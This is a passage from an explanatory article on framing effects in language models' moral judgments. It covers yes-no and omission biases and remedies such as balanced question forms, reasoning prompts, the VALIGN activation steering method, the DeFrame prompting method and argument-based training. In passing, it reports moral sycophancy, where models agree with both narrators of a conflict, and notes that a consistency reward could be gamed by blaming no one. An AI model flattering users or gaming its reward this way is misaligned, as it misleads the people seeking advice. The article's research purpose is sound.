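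Asking each question in four forms takes four times as many calls to the model, so a service that receives 10,000 moral questions a day would make 40,000 calls. It would make more if it repeated each form to average out random variation in the answers. A person or another model call also has to write the reversed question without changing the facts.

The average also understates how strongly a model favours an option. In an earlier example, a model slightly in favour of an action endorsed it 98% of the time when "yes" supported it and 12% when "no" did. The average is 55%, barely on the correct side, but by the same formula the model would endorse the action 73% of the time if the format had no effect. If the bias is so strong that the model says "no" to all four forms, the answers split evenly and don't show which option it favours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this when it didn't reason.

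Balancing the labels and their order doesn't remove verdict attachment, such as the pull toward affirming that *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found in GPT-5.6-Luna. Also reversing the question gives a fairer estimate of Luna's stance, because the pull then favors the action in one version and counts against it in the other. But this corrects only the estimate, and a user who asks Luna a single question still gets an answer subject to that pull.

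Asking for a free-text answer avoids some of these problems. The model names a course of action in its own words, and a second call transcribes the decision into the format the software needs. This takes two calls instead of four, and it recovered a fairly stable ordering of the dilemmas even from Sonnet 4.5. The transcriber needs the option of recording that the model chose neither course, or it will record decisions the model didn't make. Free text won't remove the inconsistency if the model's view actually changes when a narrator adds a self-justification to the story.

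### Prompting for more thought

The obvious remedy for too little effort is to ask a model to think before it answers. Lee and colleagues tried four prompts that do this on their paired dilemmas, where answering "no" to both dilemmas in a pair means doing nothing both times. The table shows the results averaged over eight models.

| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
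|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed case, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Thinking step by step halved the rate of double "no", but only about half of the answers that changed became consistent. The rest became double "yes", which is just as inconsistent. Llama 3.1 70B became less consistent overall, giving the same outcome in 75% of pairs instead of 84%. Its double "no" answers still became slightly rarer, so a developer who measured only omission bias would have counted this as a success.

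Stating a principle first looks weaker in the table mainly because of Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate of double "no" rose from 49% to 90% with this prompt. The other seven models gave the same outcome in 76% of pairs on average, compared with 74% when they thought step by step.

In one case, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving medicine to poor patients. Llama 3.1 70B originally answered "no" both to reporting the colleague and to withdrawing a report that was about to go out. When it reasoned before answering, in both versions it considered what the patients would lose, and it still answered "no" to reporting but "yes" to withdrawing.

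Lee and colleagues think the prompts had different effects because of the order of their steps. The two harmful prompts asked for a tentative answer first, and the later reasoning may have served to justify it. This is plausible, but those prompts also contained other instructions that could have confused the models. A better test would remove only the request for a tentative answer.

### Spending effort where it matters

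The resource-rational remedy is to have a model choose between applying a rule and simulating a negotiation, depending on the stakes and how unusual the case is. This avoids wasting computation on easy cases, as reasoning about everything would. Levine and colleagues prompted models to do this, and the models followed the instructions fairly well. They also propose ways to train models to do it, but haven't tested them.

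One proposal is to supervise a model's reasoning steps by training it on examples in which someone works through a case using one of the contractualist mechanisms. The examples could come from philosophers, professional mediators or suitably prompted models. Another proposal is to have AI systems debate a case. One system might argue for the roommate and another for the colleagues on the call, and a human committee would accept or reject the agreement they reached. Developers could then train a model on the accepted agreements or the reasoning behind them.

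Levine and colleagues also suggest a reward that penalizes computation. If a developer also gave more points for a right answer about a kidney transplant than for one about a lost umbrella, the model could learn to reason longer about the transplant than about the umbrella.

Adding stakes to a token penalty like Oh and Gobet's would require someone to decide how much each case matters and which answer is right. The resulting reward would also leave some inconsistencies in place by design, since a model that saves effort on small matters will sometimes apply the wrong rule to them. It may not reduce format effects either, since extra reasoning didn't weaken Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias toward the word "no".

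### Changing the model's internal activity

If training has linked certain wordings to certain verdicts, the link is in the model's weights. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to counteract such links while the model runs, without retraining it. They first built a set of 24,070 two-option cases. About two thirds are conflicts between social roles, such as a duty to a friend and a duty at work. Most of the rest come from the US Supreme Court, and the remainder are moral dilemmas and medical triage cases.

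They then reworded the cases by describing the situation in terms of a particular value, changing whether the consequences sounded immediate or distant, or making an option more vivid. For example, "a post with harmful ideology" became either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate".

Three small open models reversed 36% to 47% of their decisions after rewording in terms of values, compared with 18% to 22% after ordinary paraphrasing. Vivid wording was no more disruptive than paraphrasing. The researchers slanted each new wording toward the option that the model had not chosen, so these rates do not estimate how often decisions would change in ordinary use. The wordings also may not be equivalent. Calling a post "unsafe for people" makes a claim that calling it "contested" does not, so some of the reversals may be reasonable.

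Their remedy, VALIGN, has three parts. An instruction in the system message tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to let its core values guide it. The software then changes the model's activity about two thirds of the way through the network. It adds a direction w, taken from the model's activity when someone asks which values it uses to make decisions. Finally, it removes the four directions along which activity varied most when the researchers changed the time frame or the vividness:

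new activity = (h + αw) − the part of (h + αw) that lies along those four directions

Here h is the original activity and α sets the strength of the push. Suppose h has only two numbers, (3, 2), with w = (1, 0) and α = 1, and framing affects only the second number. Adding w gives (4, 2), and removing the framing direction then gives (4, 0). If more urgent wording had raised the second number from 2 to 5, the result would still be (4, 0).

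The table shows how often the new wordings reversed a decision, averaged over the three kinds of framing.

| Model | No remedy | Told to be objective | Value instruction alone | Full VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

VALIGN reduced reversals in all three models, but most of the benefit for Qwen came from the instruction, which any developer can add without access to the model's activity. When Hwang and colleagues put the instruction before or after the question instead of in the system message, it didn't help Llama or Mistral and helped Qwen less.

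The results for the other remedies are puzzling. Telling the models to be objective made reversals more common, and so did asking for reasoning first or using an earlier method of steering activity. Models told to be objective reversed their judgments about half the time, roughly as often as if they had chosen at random. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning first usually improved consistency, so it seems unlikely that such prompts are generally this harmful. VALIGN reduced reversals in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, from 86% to 38%, but it is unclear why this model started with three times the smaller model's rate. Other researchers should repeat these comparisons before anyone relies on them.

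More stable judgments were not always more accurate. VALIGN raised accuracy on reworded triage cases by up to 8 percentage points. On the role conflicts, it raised Qwen's accuracy but lowered Llama's by 5 to 14 points, and it lowered Mistral's by 19 points when the wording emphasised a value. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the values VALIGN reinforces may conflict with the obligations in these role conflicts.

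### Making the model look at both wordings

A related method addresses social stereotypes by changing only the prompts. A model may respond differently to "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men", although they express much the same stereotype. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has models answer a question, rewrite the question with the opposite framing, draft a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revise the answer. This takes four model calls per question, compared with one to three for the other prompting methods tested.

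On a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the method reduced the average gap in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92% across eight small open models. The other methods often reduced bias overall but left much of that gap, so a framing effect can remain even when average bias falls.

Two differences may explain why this worked when Lee and colleagues' reversed-case prompt nearly doubled the rate of double "no". The models in *DeFrame* wrote out the reversed question, while Lee and colleagues' models only had to imagine the reversed case. Perhaps more importantly, the correct answer to each stereotype question was "unknown", because the story left out the information needed to choose. A model can become consistent on such questions by declining to choose, but the person on the call has to either leave or stay. On open-ended requests, which had no "unknown" option,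 the method reduced Llama 3.1 8B's gap by only about 46%.

### Training a model to argue well

Developers could also try to train better moral judgment directly. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. The researchers used Gemma 4 4B, a small open model, and dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*.

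A larger model translated each dilemma into logic, and a program checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. For example, a man with no money can either feed a starving child by stealing bread or refrain from stealing, but not both. This left 156 dilemmas, which the model had to argue from the perspective of five ethical theories.

The model wrote eight arguments for each combination of dilemma and theory. It then judged every pair of these arguments in both orders, making 56 comparisons. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training rewarded the arguments that won. The reward did not measure whether a verdict was right, or whether the model would give a compatible verdict to the other person in the conflict.

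After training, swapping the positions of the options changed the model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas less than half as often as before. The model also gave far fewer hedged answers. The researchers then tested it on 1,391 everyday requests for advice, including versions of the same conflict told from each side. On these requests, the model showed no such improvement in moral sycophancy, meaning agreement with both narrators, or in how often it accepted the user's framing.

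The researchers compared this with putting four worked examples in the original model's prompt, without training. They chose the examples either at random or to discourage the failures they were testing for.

| Measure | Original model | After training | Random examples | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with option order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Indirect answers | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
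| Agrees with both narrators | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |

Four targeted examples reduced order effects and moral sycophancy more than training did, and required almost no resources. But they made the model accept the user's framing more than five times as often. They also led it to call 32 of 587 clear-cut cases impossible to resolve, compared with 5 for the original model and 3 for the trained one. No version of the model was best on every measure, so a developer who looked only at order effects and moral sycophancy would choose the examples and overlook their serious side effects.

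The models scored their own indirectness and acceptance of framing, which makes those rates uncertain. A larger model rescored the answers from before and after training, and its scores put acceptance at 54.3% before and 58.6% after. The two sets of scores gave very different rates of acceptance, but both showed an increase. The model's accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options, which can be measured without a judge, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

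Poor judgment of arguments doesn't seem to explain the failure. Before training, when the model gave the same verdict on a pair of human-written arguments in both orders, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time. Training rewarded words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style, so the model may have learned to sound decisive. A suggested but untested explanation is that accepting the premises in the prompt is the easiest way to reach a firm verdict. The gain in consistency was also narrow. After training, the model reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs when the order of the human-written arguments was swapped, up from 29.9%.

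The researchers trained one small model with one kind of reward, and they trained each version only once. Two variations, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the reasoning text, still had smaller order effects but produced more moral sycophancy. The study is good evidence that rewarding arguments doesn't automatically improve moral judgment. It is weaker evidence about rewarding compatible verdicts to both sides, which a developer could do directly. That reward would need careful design, because a model could earn it by telling everyone that nobody was at fault.

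### Are some biases worth keeping?

Removing a heuristic can make decisions worse if the heuristic suits the situations in which people use it. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that cognitive biases often help people reach satisfactory decisions, and that developers should not assume less bias is better. They add that correcting a bias is never neutral. If a self-driving car can either stay on course and hit three pedestrians or turn and hit one, both options are choices, and whoever corrects a bias toward inaction has to decide which one the car should take.

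Suppose a model leans toward "no", and 100 people ask it whether to do something drastic, such as stopping a medication. If 80 of the plans are unwise and the model can't distinguish them from the sensible ones, always answering "no" gives good advice 80 times, while answering at random does so about 50 times. A developer who removed the lean toward "no" without replacing it would therefore make the advice worse.

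The useful part of a yes-no bias is caution about drastic acts, which doesn't require a preference for the word "no". If someone asks "Should I keep taking my medication?", a cautious adviser says "yes", while a model with the bias may still say "no". A developer can therefore remove the bias and keep the caution. Omission bias is harder to correct, because doing nothing often is safer when an adviser knows little about the situation.

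Dentella and colleagues extend their point about neutrality to the yes-no bias, where it is less convincing. It doesn't justify sensitivity to labels or order at all. Reversing "yes or no" in the instruction made Claude Haiku 4.5 far more consistent, but the order of those words changes nothing about anyone's situation, so sensitivity to their order can't be a sensible adaptation to any environment. Averaging over the two orders doesn't impose a developer's values either, because the answer still depends on the model's own stance.

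### Choosing and testing a remedy

A developer who finds a double "no" could proceed as follows:

1. **Find the cause.** Repeat the identical question to measure chance. Then change the labels and order, ask for a decision in free text, and vary the reasoning budget, one at a time. If the free-text decision stays the same while the "yes" or "no" changes, suspect the format. If extra reasoning makes the answers agree, suspect too little effort. If the decision itself still follows the wording, compare the model with its base version to see whether post-training is responsible.
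2. **Choose the remedy for that cause.** Use balanced forms or free text for a format effect, and reasoning before the verdict for too little effort. For a bias from training, try an instruction in the system message first, since it costs little, before steering the model's activity or retraining it. If the new wording carries relevant information, leave the change of judgment alone.
3. **Test on new wordings.** Use wordings and dilemmas that played no part in choosing the remedy, and count double "yes" as well as double "no".
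4. **Test on cases where the judgment ought to change.** If the roommate has already reached a doctor, the advice about leaving the call may need to change. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. The judgment about a loud New Year's Eve party should change if every affected neighbour has agreed to it.

Suppose a model changes its verdict in 30 of 100 pairs of cases that differ only in wording, and in 80 of 100 pairs that differ in a relevant fact. After a correction, those numbers fall to 10 and 55. The correction has prevented 20 unjustified changes and 25 justified ones, so the model is more consistent but may give worse advice.
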